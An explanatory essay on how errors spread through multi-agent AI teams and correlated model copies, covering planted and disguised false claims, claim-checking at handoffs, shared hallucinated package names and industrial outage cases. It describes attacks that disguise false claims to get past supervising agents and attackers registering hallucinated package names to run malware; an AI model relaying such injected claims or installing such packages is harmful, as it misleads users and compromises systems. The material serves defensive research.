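Xie and colleagues also planted a meaningful claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They built teams of three or four agents in six popular frameworks, which are software kits for connecting agents. In LangChain and MetaGPT, each agent passes its work to the next. LangGraph and CrewAI use a supervisor agent that assigns tasks to worker agents. In AutoGen and CAMEL, all the agents share one conversation.

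When the notice began with the agent that starts the work, every agent adopted it in five of the six frameworks. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% did. The notice moved one agent at a time through teams arranged in a line, but it reached most of the team by the second step in LangGraph and spread within three steps in the shared conversations. The reviewers or testers on these teams did not reliably stop it.

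In CrewAI and LangGraph, the two frameworks with a supervisor, the infection rate depended heavily on which agent started with the false notice. It was 100% in both when the supervisor had it, but 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when an ordinary worker did. A worker's output reaches the rest of the team only through the supervisor, which may omit or reject the claim.

The spread model predicts that the supervisor is the more dangerous starting point, but by much less than was observed. For a supervisor with three workers, a claim that begins with the supervisor should have an early lead of only √3, or about 1.7 times, over one that begins with a worker, and with almost no recovery both should eventually reach everyone. The observed ratios were 6.3 and 10.3. The model probably underestimates the difference because it uses the same β for messages in both directions, while a worker treats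 the supervisor's messages as instructions and the supervisor treats the worker's as reports.

These experiments probably overstate how readily an ordinary error spreads. The researchers put the notice in the agent's system instructions, which a developer writes before the work begins. Developers train language models to follow those instructions, so an agent that passed on the notice was partly doing what it was trained to do. The results therefore show what happens once an agent fully accepts a claim, but not how often agents come to accept one.

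Xie and colleagues tested that question more directly by inserting a false claim into the team's work as an ordinary message and checking whether it reached the final result. They used three kinds of task (data analysis, maths problems and science questions) and made 60 runs for each combination of framework and task. When they simply stated the claim, it reached the final result in few or no runs for almost every combination. The exceptions were two combinations at about 12% and MetaGPT on maths problems at 46.7%.

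When the researchers instead disguised the claim as a legitimate part of the work, as an attacker would, it reached the final result in more than three quarters of runs in every framework except CrewAI, and often in every run. In CrewAI it reached the final result in 32% to 52% of runs. LangGraph has the same layout as CrewAI but let the disguised claims through in at least 98% of runs, so a team's layout is a poor guide to its safety without knowing how the software routes and summarises messages.

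The true rate for accidental errors probably lies between these two sets of figures and varies a lot with the task. Nobody disguises an accidental error, which suggests a rate near the low figures. But the planner's sentence about euros arrives in the right format, on the right subject and from the agent whose job is to supply it, and those features did much to make the disguised claims persuasive.

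### Measuring each agent separately

A single β for the whole team also hides differences between agents. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents REPA, a method that estimates how each agent responds to errors and then combines the estimates.

REPA runs the same question through the same team of agents twice, once unchanged and once with an error added to the material. A separate language model scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed between the two runs. It gives separate scores for factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the sources and irrelevance. From many such pairs of runs, REPA estimates how the messages an agent receives combine to change its input, and how that change affects its output.

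With a single type of error and a simple chain of three agents, the prediction is a product:

**change in the final answer = change at the source × r₁ × r₂ × r₃**

Each r is the fraction of a change that the agent passes on. For example, if the three agents pass on 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, 36% of the original change reaches the answer. The actual method uses tables of numbers instead of single fractions, because one type of error can turn into another. When the work splits and rejoins, the method adds up the contributions from all the routes. It treats each pass through a feedback loop as a new step, so it never needs a spectral radius and has no special difficulty with one-way chains.

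Yu and colleagues tested the predictions on new questions, using three Qwen models and six ways of organising the agents. They compared REPA with a direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial one without information about the agents in between. The rank correlation between predicted and measured susceptibility, which would be 1 for a perfect ordering, averaged 0.84 for REPA and 0.47 for the regression.

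REPA did much less well at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, against 0.25 or 0.26 for the regression. A developer can therefore use it to identify which set-up an error is likely to harm most, but not to predict how great the harm will be. The scores also come from a language model. The researchers checked a newer scoring procedure against two stronger models, but that check doesn't cover the scores behind the 0.84.

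Their simpler measurements of accuracy may be more useful in practice. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, they put a factual error either into the material that all agents share or into the input of just one agent. The shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while the error given to one agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4. In one team where all agents exchange messages, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when they all saw the error.

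This result doesn't contradict the 100% adoption that Xie and colleagues found, because the experiments count different things. An agent can adopt a false claim and still give the same answer to the question. The other agents also still had the correct text to check the error against. In the invoice example, a wrong currency in the company's shared instructions is much more worrying than one worker's misreading, even without the added risk that agents with the same model weights may all believe it.

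Paired runs can also help to find the agent that caused a problem. The agent whose output got worse by the most may simply have received bad input, so REPA subtracts the decline expected from each agent's inputs and looks at what remains. In an exploratory test where the researchers disabled one known agent, REPA located the fault 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent with the largest decline. When they could restore only one agent's instructions, restoring those of the agent REPA identified raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, almost the 32% of the undamaged team.

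They then used REPA to choose one agent to receive documents from a search. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over a team with no search, for 16% more tokens. Most of that gain could come from having documents at all, so a fairer comparison is between different choices of which agents receive them. Giving them to the chosen agent used fewer tokens and was more accurate than giving them to the agents at the start of the workflow. Compared with giving them to every agent, it used 55% to 60% of the tokens, with accuracy 2 points lower on one model, 4 points higher on another, and more clearly lower on the third. The test shows a way to improve answers with relatively few extra tokens, but because the researchers didn't plant any errors, it doesn't directly show that search stops an error from spreading.

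### Errors that shrink along a chain

Agents that pass work along can also improve it. The main experiment in *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tracked errors that models made on their own, rather than planted errors. Each agent in a line received the question and all the previous answers, then wrote an improved answer. The researchers ran the experiment 500 times on ten subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, using two agents in half the runs and three in the other half.

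The researchers split the answers into separate claims and gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1. The score is higher when reference facts and a judging model give the claims less support. In chains of three agents, it fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Of the claims the researchers tracked from one agent to the next, 35.2% were corrected, 19.4% were weakened, 21.3% stayed unchanged and 7.3% got worse.

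Some of the improvement came from agents deleting 11.4% of the claims, which left fewer that could be unsupported. In another 3.8% of cases, they corrupted or removed correct information. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the chain of three agents, slightly below the 0.792 that a single agent scored.

In the main experiment, the averages for each model exactly match the averages for each position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA-3-70B always went third. LLaMA also had the lowest hallucination score, so the decline could reflect a better model going last. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried other orders. The final score was 0.263 or 0.271 with LLaMA last, and 0.326 or 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 averaged about 0.418 when it went first, so reading earlier answers seems to have helped it. But the choice of the last model clearly explains part of the result,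 and ending a chain with a weaker model may undo some of the earlier models' improvements.

Errors mostly shrank here because the agents' task was to improve an answer and the models' training had covered a good deal about photosynthesis. The notice about the data source spread easily because training doesn't cover where a company keeps its data this month, or which currency a particular supplier uses. A second agent is probably most useful for claims it can check against its training, and of little use for local facts unless someone gives it access to the original document.

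### Which structures make fewer errors

The largest comparison of structures is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models, alone and in four kinds of team, on six sets of tasks. A team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member could take fewer steps. The table gives an "error amplification" factor for each kind of team and its change in success rate, relative to a single agent, on two of the task sets.

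| Team | How the agents connect | Amplification factor | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No contact; the software joins their answers | 17.2 | +57% | −70% |
| Decentralised | All of them read each other and debate | 7.8 | +75% | −42% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some direct contact | 5.1 | +73% | −39% |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns and combines the work | 4.4 | +81% | −50% |

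The amplification column's factor of 17 for independent agents estimates how much extra work arises when coordination goes wrong, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. It does not mean that independent agents make 17 times as many errors. The teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. Averaged over all tasks, independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time and single agents 46.6%, so independent teams failed about 1.18 times as often.

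The figure of 17.2 couldn't be a ratio of error rates anyway. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), which cites the same factors, applies the assumptions behind the pⁿ formula to a job split among n agents. The job then fails at most n times as often as any one agent. Kim and colleagues' teams had at most four agents, so under these assumptions the ratio can't exceed 4. A coordinator that catches half the errors lowers that limit to 2.

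The factor didn't predict success well either. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other differences between teams, it had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.658). Centralised teams had the lowest factor but did worse at planning than two of the other kinds of team.

The type of task mattered far more. In financial analysis, where one agent can study company filings while another reads the news, a centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, cutting failures by over 40%. The independent team got most of that improvement without any checking, so dividing the work seems to have helped more than catching errors.

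In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, so only the third did useful work. The messages between agents used up the budget. These losses are weak evidence that errors spread from agent to agent, because the agents may just have had too little of the budget left for reasoning.

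Across all the setups tested, teams of agents did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, though results varied enormously. Teams tended to do worse when a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time. The models tested were all from 2025 or earlier. Many current models would exceed that success rate on many of these tasks, so the case for adding agents just to improve accuracy has probably weakened.

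### Checking claims at the handoff

Companies will still use teams of agents, for speed or because different departments own different agents. One remedy is to check the messages between agents. Xie and colleagues wrote a program that sits between the agents and keeps a lineage graph, which records each claim, its source, and the claims that support or contradict it.

The program splits each message into individual claims and compares them with the claims it has already confirmed. If a claim follows from the confirmed ones, it goes through. If it contradicts them, the program holds the message back and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, the program removes the claim and lets the rest of the message continue, so the team doesn't get stuck.

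Most of the difficulty comes from claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts, such as "All suppliers in this batch bill in euros." The program has three settings for these claims. The fastest setting passes them on labeled as uncertain. The strict setting looks up all of them in outside sources. The balanced setting looks up only those from influential agents, such as supervisors and agents that write summaries, and labels the rest.

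The researchers tested the program in three frameworks, using both openly stated and disguised false claims. They compared the program with having each agent review its own message before sending it.

| Method | Final results free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Lineage graph, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
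| Lineage graph, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Lineage graph, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The balanced setting seems to be the best tradeoff, since it did almost as well as the strict one with little more than half the tokens. This fits the earlier finding that errors from a supervisor are the ones that spread. These results are averages, though. In LangGraph, the fast setting kept one kind of disguised claim out of only 58.3% of final results, and even the strict setting kept another kind out of only 76.7%.

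Detecting a false claim does little good unless the program also blocks it. When the researchers turned off blocking but kept all the checks, only 3.1% of final results were clean, about the same as with no protection, and the checks still used a lot of tokens. Blocking too much can leave the agents without a usable result. Two rival methods, one blocking whole messages and the other whole handoffs, kept the false claim out of more than three quarters of results, but only 11% and 16% of runs produced anything usable. Removing only the false claim leaves the rest of the message for the next agent to use.

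The program also lowered the β estimated from the logs. In LangGraph, β fell from 0.42 without protection to 0.04 with strict checking, and the share of agents with the false claim at the end fell from 80% to 4%. The estimated recovery rate, δ, was zero, so by the condition βρ(A) > δ the claim should still have spread in the protected team, but it spread too slowly to matter before the job was finished.

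This kind of checking needs a reliable source. The researchers had built a knowledge base for their tasks, but in a real company, the program checking the invoice would need the original document or an up-to-date supplier record. If that record is wrong too, the error will pass the check.

The comparison with earlier claims can also go wrong. In a test on a set drawn mainly from real agent messages, the small language model that did this job mislabelled 2.3% of unsupported claims as supported. Because few claims in the test had real support, these errors made up one in five of the claims it passed. A larger version of the model made no such mistakes on the same test, and the researchers used the small one only because their computing power was limited. The program adds every claim that passes to its record of confirmed claims and judges later messages against that record. If a false claim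 gets in, the program may then send back the agent that correctly reports a dollar invoice.

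## Why many copies make the same mistake

Agents can make the same mistake without exchanging messages. The 200 invoice agents whose instructions didn't mention currency all entered euros for dollar invoices, though none had read another's output.

Copies of an agent usually share the same weights (the model's parameters), instructions, tools, reference data and configuration (settings such as a form's default currency). A fault in any of these can make every copy put euros on a dollar invoice, and each kind of fault needs a different repair.

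| What the copies share | How it could cause the error | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model tends to read a bare "1,000" as euros | Use another model, or wait for the provider to retrain this one |
| Instructions | They never mention currency | Rewrite them |
| Tools | The program that reads the invoice drops the dollar sign | Fix the program |
| Data | The supplier's record lists the wrong currency | Correct the record |
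| Configuration | The entry form defaults to euros | Change the setting |

One way to find the cause is to change one of the five candidates and rerun an invoice that went wrong. If another company's model also enters euros, the weights are probably not the cause, and switching models would waste money. The reading program may, for example, be dropping the dollar sign before any model receives the text. A single rerun is weak evidence, though, because a model's output varies by chance and different models share some errors.

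The weights are the hardest of the five to repair because the company using an agent usually can't change them, and they affect every job the model does. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending it the same message. Its decisions about how to respond are therefore "more like *policies* than individual choices". The passage is about requests that some people might misuse, but the reasoning also applies to honest mistakes. A model that misjudges one kind of invoice will probably misjudge it wherever it appears.

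### What correlation does to a vote

Suppose three checkers each get 10% of invoices wrong, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

**3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028**

If three checkers are each wrong on 10% of invoices and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the errors are perfectly correlated, all three checkers fail on the same invoices and the vote is wrong 10% of the time, no better than one checker.

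Most real cases lie somewhere between. If r is the correlation between any two checkers' errors, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect, then n checkers are worth roughly this many independent ones:

**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)**

Nine checkers with r = 0.6 are equivalent to 9 / 5.8, or about 1.6, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, so even a thousand such checkers are equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

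The formula comes from the statistics of averages and assumes that the checkers' results are averaged, that every checker's errors have the same variance (a measure of how widely they scatter), and that the correlation is the same for every pair. It is only a rough guide to a yes-or-no vote, because r alone doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. If three checkers are each wrong 10% of the time and r is 0.6, the majority can be wrong anywhere from 6.4% to 13.6% of the time. The rate reaches 13.6%, which is worse than using one checker, when no checker ever errs alone.

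A single r can also hide large differences between kinds of error. Copies might misread smudged digits almost independently but all make the same mistake about currency.

Correlation weakens review in the same way. If a writer and a reviewer each err at rate e, the reviewer misses this share of the writer's errors:

**share missed = e + (1 − e) r**

At e = 10%, an independent reviewer misses 10% of the writer's errors. A reviewer with r = 0.6 misses 64%, so the share caught, d in the repair formula, drops from 90% to 36%. A company that tested this reviewer separately from the writer would see only that it is right 90% of the time.

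### Packages that don't exist

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code they download from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for the language Python and npm for JavaScript. When a language model writes code, it sometimes tries to use a package that doesn't exist. Researchers can easily count these errors by checking each package name against the registry.

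In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. At least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The researchers then took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the requests and in none of them for 39%.

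If every invented name had an even chance of recurring on each run, only about one in 1,000 would recur all ten times. There seem to be both chance errors and stable errors that the model makes almost every time. Running the model again catches the chance errors but not the stable ones, which voting by copies, as in MAKER, would confirm. Restricting the models to their more probable words slightly raised the rate of invented names on average.

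A model doesn't always repeat an error when the question changes. Spracklen and colleagues showed four models a mixture of real and invented package names and asked whether each was valid. Three were right more than 75% of the time about names from their own code, while the fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. A copy asked to check every package name may therefore catch errors that it would repeat if asked to write the same program again.

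The check would raise many false alarms, though. If 5% of names are invented and the model judges both real and invented names correctly 75% of the time, about six in seven of the names it rejects are real.

Newer models still invent packages. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same requests on five models that four companies released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named didn't exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024.

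The five models together invented 2,282 different names, and all five invented 104 of them. Those 104 are under 5% of the names, but by the study's counts they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. The most common inventions are therefore also the ones that models are most likely to share, so mixing models may prevent fewer errors than the small number of shared names suggests. The 42% figure doesn't mean that a second model would repeat that share of the first one's errors, because two models can invent the same name in response to different requests.

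Churilov suggests that these names come from shared training data and from naming patterns that models apply too broadly. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember has modules whose names look like those of separate packages, but it ships them only inside its main package. All five models tried to install some of these modules separately. If web tutorials encourage the same guess, correcting one provider's models won't correct the others.

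Recurring names are also useful to attackers. An agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist gets an error message. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code. Such attacks seem to be rare so far. Within about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders who reserved the names to keep attackers out.

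### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines a much broader range of errors than made-up package names. It uses existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, it counts how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

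On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

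The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both have erred. It differs from the r in the earlier formulas, which also depends on how often the models err together. The comparison with random guessing probably makes the models look more alike than they are, because some wrong answers are more common than others, among people as well as models. If an answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as agreeing on an error. That would happen most often with accurate models, so it could explain part of the trend.

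Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

**similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 0.3%, so they would agree 81.3% of the time by chance. If they give the same answer 90% of the time, their similarity is about 0.46. The full measure uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, not just its final choice.

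The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests. Question difficulty explained little of the rise.

More accurate models also make fewer errors, and that can outweigh the higher correlation. In a hypothetical example, two models that each err 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, are both wrong 8.8% of the time. If better versions each err 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong only 3.1% of the time. A company is better off with the new pair as long as it doesn't assume that the second check works as well as it used to, because the second model now misses 62% of the first one's errors instead of 44%.

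The package data only partly fit the broader findings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from the same company, yet of the package names that either model invented, only 17.6% were invented by both, less than the 21.9% average for all pairs. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies, shared 34.2%. Knowing who made two models is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how much their mistakes overlap on the actual task.

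Mixing models is probably still worthwhile where errors would do serious harm. Kim, Garg and colleagues call it "not a panacea", which seems fair because it can reduce errors that come from the models' weights but not those caused by missing instructions or a wrong supplier record.

### When a model marks similar work

Shared errors can also make an agent's work look better than it is. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it. Better models could have earned higher marks by being right, so the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The correlation between marks and similarity shrank but remained between 0.35 and 0.65 for the nine judges.

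Qwen2.5-72B, used as a judge, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. It therefore ranked the small Qwen model higher, even though that model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions with an answer key, and the Llama model scored 51%.

Mistakes get past judge models partly because a judge that shares the writer model's false belief marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge that is wrong about a question also rejects the right answer. They recommend using questions with known answers to measure each judge's bias towards each model it marks.

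For invoices, that means testing the reviewer on entries a person has verified, including some the writing agent got wrong. Giving the reviewer the original invoice probably helps more than running it on a different model.

### When everyone picks the best model

When many companies choose the same model, the result is called an algorithmic monoculture. The term is borrowed from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argued that a monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. Each company may gain by switching to a more accurate algorithm, but their decisions may be worse overall once they have all switched.

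In an invented example, two firms choose in random order, each hiring one person from the same ten applicants. A firm's own recruiter identifies the best applicant 60% of the time, and an algorithm does so 75% of the time. When the algorithm doesn't rank the best applicant first, that person is equally likely to be in any of the other nine places.

If both firms use their own recruiters, and the recruiters err independently, one of the firms hires the best applicant 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). If both use the algorithm, this falls to about 78%, because the second firm works from the same flawed ranking as the first. But if one firm went back to its recruiter while its rival kept using the algorithm, it would lower its own chance of hiring the best applicant from 38.9% to 37.5%, so neither has a reason to switch.

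The argument holds only if the firms compete for the same applicants, their recruiters' errors are fairly independent, and the algorithm is better than a recruiter, but not by too much. In this example, the firms as a group do better with the algorithm once it finds the best applicant more than 82% of the time.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* therefore identifies a loss that is possible but not inevitable. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the size of the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Kim, Garg and colleagues describe an argument by Peng and Garg that applicants can benefit on average, because those who get several offers have more choice.

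Averages are a poor measure of how often every firm rejects the same applicant. In a simulation with real résumés, Kim, Garg and colleagues had up to 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Not all of these rejections are mistakes, since 20 perfectly accurate firms would all reject the same 75%. But if the models make the same mistake about someone's résumé, applying to other firms won't help that person.

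The older worry about a shock applies to companies that process their own invoices, but the hiring argument doesn't, because they aren't competing for the same invoices. Suppose each of 100 such companies independently has a 2% chance of a serious accounting failure in a given month. If they all switch to a better model that cuts the risk to 1% but makes them fail together, the expected number of failures falls from two a month to one. But in one month out of 100, on average, all 100 companies fail at once and compete for the same outside help.

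### Correcting every copy at once

One change can correct every copy, whereas people would need retraining one by one. But this works only if someone identifies the right cause and the running copies pick up the change. An agent that loads its instructions when it starts may follow the old ones until it restarts. A department that made its own version of the instructions won't get the correction at all. Entries that are already wrong stay wrong until someone repairs them.

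Applying the same fix to every copy of a model can reduce a shared mistake or make it worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared ways to stop models inventing package names without retraining them. For Python, giving the models relevant information from an outside source cut the average share of invented packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. Always choosing the most probable word cut it to 19.3%, an improvement that Spracklen and colleagues had not seen with similar settings. But three of the seven defences made things worse. One of these, DoLa, which changes how the model chooses its words, raised the share to 32.3%. A company that applied DoLa to every copy without testing it could have made all of them invent more packages.

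A correction can also replace one shared error with another. The 200 invoice agents from the first example process 24,000 invoices an hour and make errors on the 5% that are in dollars, or 1,200 an hour. Someone adds the instruction "Treat amounts marked $ as US dollars." The agents then get US invoices right but misread those in Canadian and Australian dollars. If these are 0.5% of the total, the agents make 120 errors an hour. That is a tenfold improvement, but the remaining errors are easier to overlook, because a random sample would need about 600 invoices for a 95% chance of including one.

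Fixes that rely on an outside record carry a similar risk. Looking up every package in the registry would catch names that don't exist, but it would approve a malicious package that an attacker had already registered under an invented name. Churilov describes the same weakness in a method that retrains models using the registry to determine which names are real. If an attacker registers an invented name first, the retraining could reinforce the error it was meant to remove.

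The speed of correction also matters. Anthropic wants people to be able to oversee and correct Claude partly because a version of the model could have harmful values or mistaken views, which people would need to correct "before they proliferate".

Providers can update a model without the user's knowledge. Churilov requested DeepSeek's model through a general name that was supposed to mean V3.2, but a newer model, V4 Flash, appears in some records from the same period. DeepSeek doesn't let users of this service stay on a fixed version, so the model may have changed during the experiment or soon after. An update can correct an error for all of a provider's customers at once, or introduce a new one. If a provider offers fixed versions, a company can test each new one before switching, but it keeps the old version's errors until it switches.

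## How far a mistake spreads before it is stopped

The 200 invoice agents make 20 wrong entries a minute until someone stops them. Their exposure time has four parts:

**exposure time = detection + diagnosis + decision to stop + time for the stop to take effect**

Detection lasts until a person notices the problem or a program flags it, and diagnosis lasts until someone knows the cause. A manager then has to decide to stop the agents, even though this also delays the 95% of invoices they get right. Finally, the stop command has to reach every copy, including those halfway through an invoice. The manager doesn't have to wait for a diagnosis, because anyone with access can switch the agents off without knowing why they write euros.

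How quickly people detect an error depends a lot on what it looks like. Suppose the accounting software checks each currency against the purchase order and rejects every wrong entry, so error messages appear within a minute. Without that check, the software accepts the entries, and the company finds out only when a supplier complains, say after 15 eight-hour working days. The table uses the same invented figures for the other three parts in both cases.

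| | Software rejects the entries | Software accepts the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 minute | 120 hours |
| Diagnosis | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Decision to stop | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Stop takes effect | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Wrong entries | 600, none of them in the accounts | 144,580, all of them in the accounts |

A faster diagnosis would help most with the rejected entries. Removing every delay after detection would prevent only 580 of the 144,580 accepted entries.

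Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused people of fraud for about two years after it began using a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013. MiDAS looked for signs of fraud in benefit claims and could accuse people without any staff member looking at the case. The agency later reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 93% were wrong. The people wrongly accused knew they were innocent, but an agency expects people accused of fraud to deny it, so their complaints probably raised little alarm.

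MiDAS was conventional automation, which follows fixed rules and uses no language model. The fast failures with the best-documented timing, at Knight Capital, CrowdStrike and Amazon, also came from conventional automation.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American trading firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and Knight lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the firm by the SEC, the US stock market regulator.

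The program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight added code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight installed it on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked. Installing the code in stages probably had little chance of revealing the problem, because orders that used the switch didn't arrive until the scheme began.

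Between 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30 on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth never detected that the customers' orders were complete, so it kept sending small orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

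Knight's senior staff saw at the opening that large positions were building in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when it was exceeded. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or give automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, which grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. An automatic stop linked to the limit could have acted within seconds if its data kept up.

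Knight therefore spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the problem and deciding to stop. Its technology team looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. With the old code restored, those servers began to run Power Peg as well, and the losses grew faster.

The rollback went wrong because the new code was all that kept Power Peg switched off, although undoing the latest change is a reasonable guess when a system fails on the day it starts doing something new. Staff could have disconnected the program from the market without knowing the cause, but Knight had no procedure for when to do so. The failure cost an average of about $10 million a minute, so even disconnecting the program by mistake for a few minutes would probably have been cheap by comparison.

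Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of its other trading. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally traded on data left over from a weekend test. The SEC criticised the firm for fixing only that problem, without considering whether other programs could also send wrong orders.

### When the repair takes longer than the mistake

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends the software small files that describe new signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a faulty file, which it withdrew 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). By then, the file had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of crashes and restarts (TechTarget, *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT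 outage*), an average of over 100,000 for each minute it was available.

CrowdStrike's July 2024 file required the software to examine 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why several rounds of testing missed the mismatch. The test files and the earlier files sent to customers all had a wildcard in the 21st position, which accepts any value, so the software never tried to read the missing input. The program that checked new files was also written for 21 inputs, so it missed the mismatch too, much as a reviewing agent can miss a mistake it shares with the writer. The July file was the first to require a specific value in the 21st position. When the software tried to read that input, it read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

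Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't fix those that were already crashing. At first, staff had to repair these by hand, but CrowdStrike introduced automated methods on 22 July. Compared with the week before the update, more than 97% of computers running the software were back online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July. Repairing most of the damage from the 78 minutes before the file was withdrawn therefore took nearly 11 days. A crash makes a mistake quicker to detect, but it can also disable the connection a company would use to send the repair.

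At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, Amazon's automated software deleted every address for its DynamoDB database service in the northern Virginia region, and then couldn't repair the fault. Many other Amazon services depend on DynamoDB, and programs find it by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address directory.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the deletion to bad timing between two copies of one program. Each copy took a plan of current addresses, checked that it was newer than the one in use, and then updated the directory one entry at a time. One copy ran unusually slowly, and its check was out of date by the time it reached DynamoDB's entry, so it replaced a newer plan with its old one. The other copy had just finished applying the newest plan and was deleting old ones, including the one now in use. This emptied the entry and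 left both copies unable to apply another plan until people corrected the problem.

Both copies did what their instructions required. An agent can have the same problem if it checks a supplier's bank details at the start of a long job and pays at the end. Checking again just before paying leaves much less time for the details to change.

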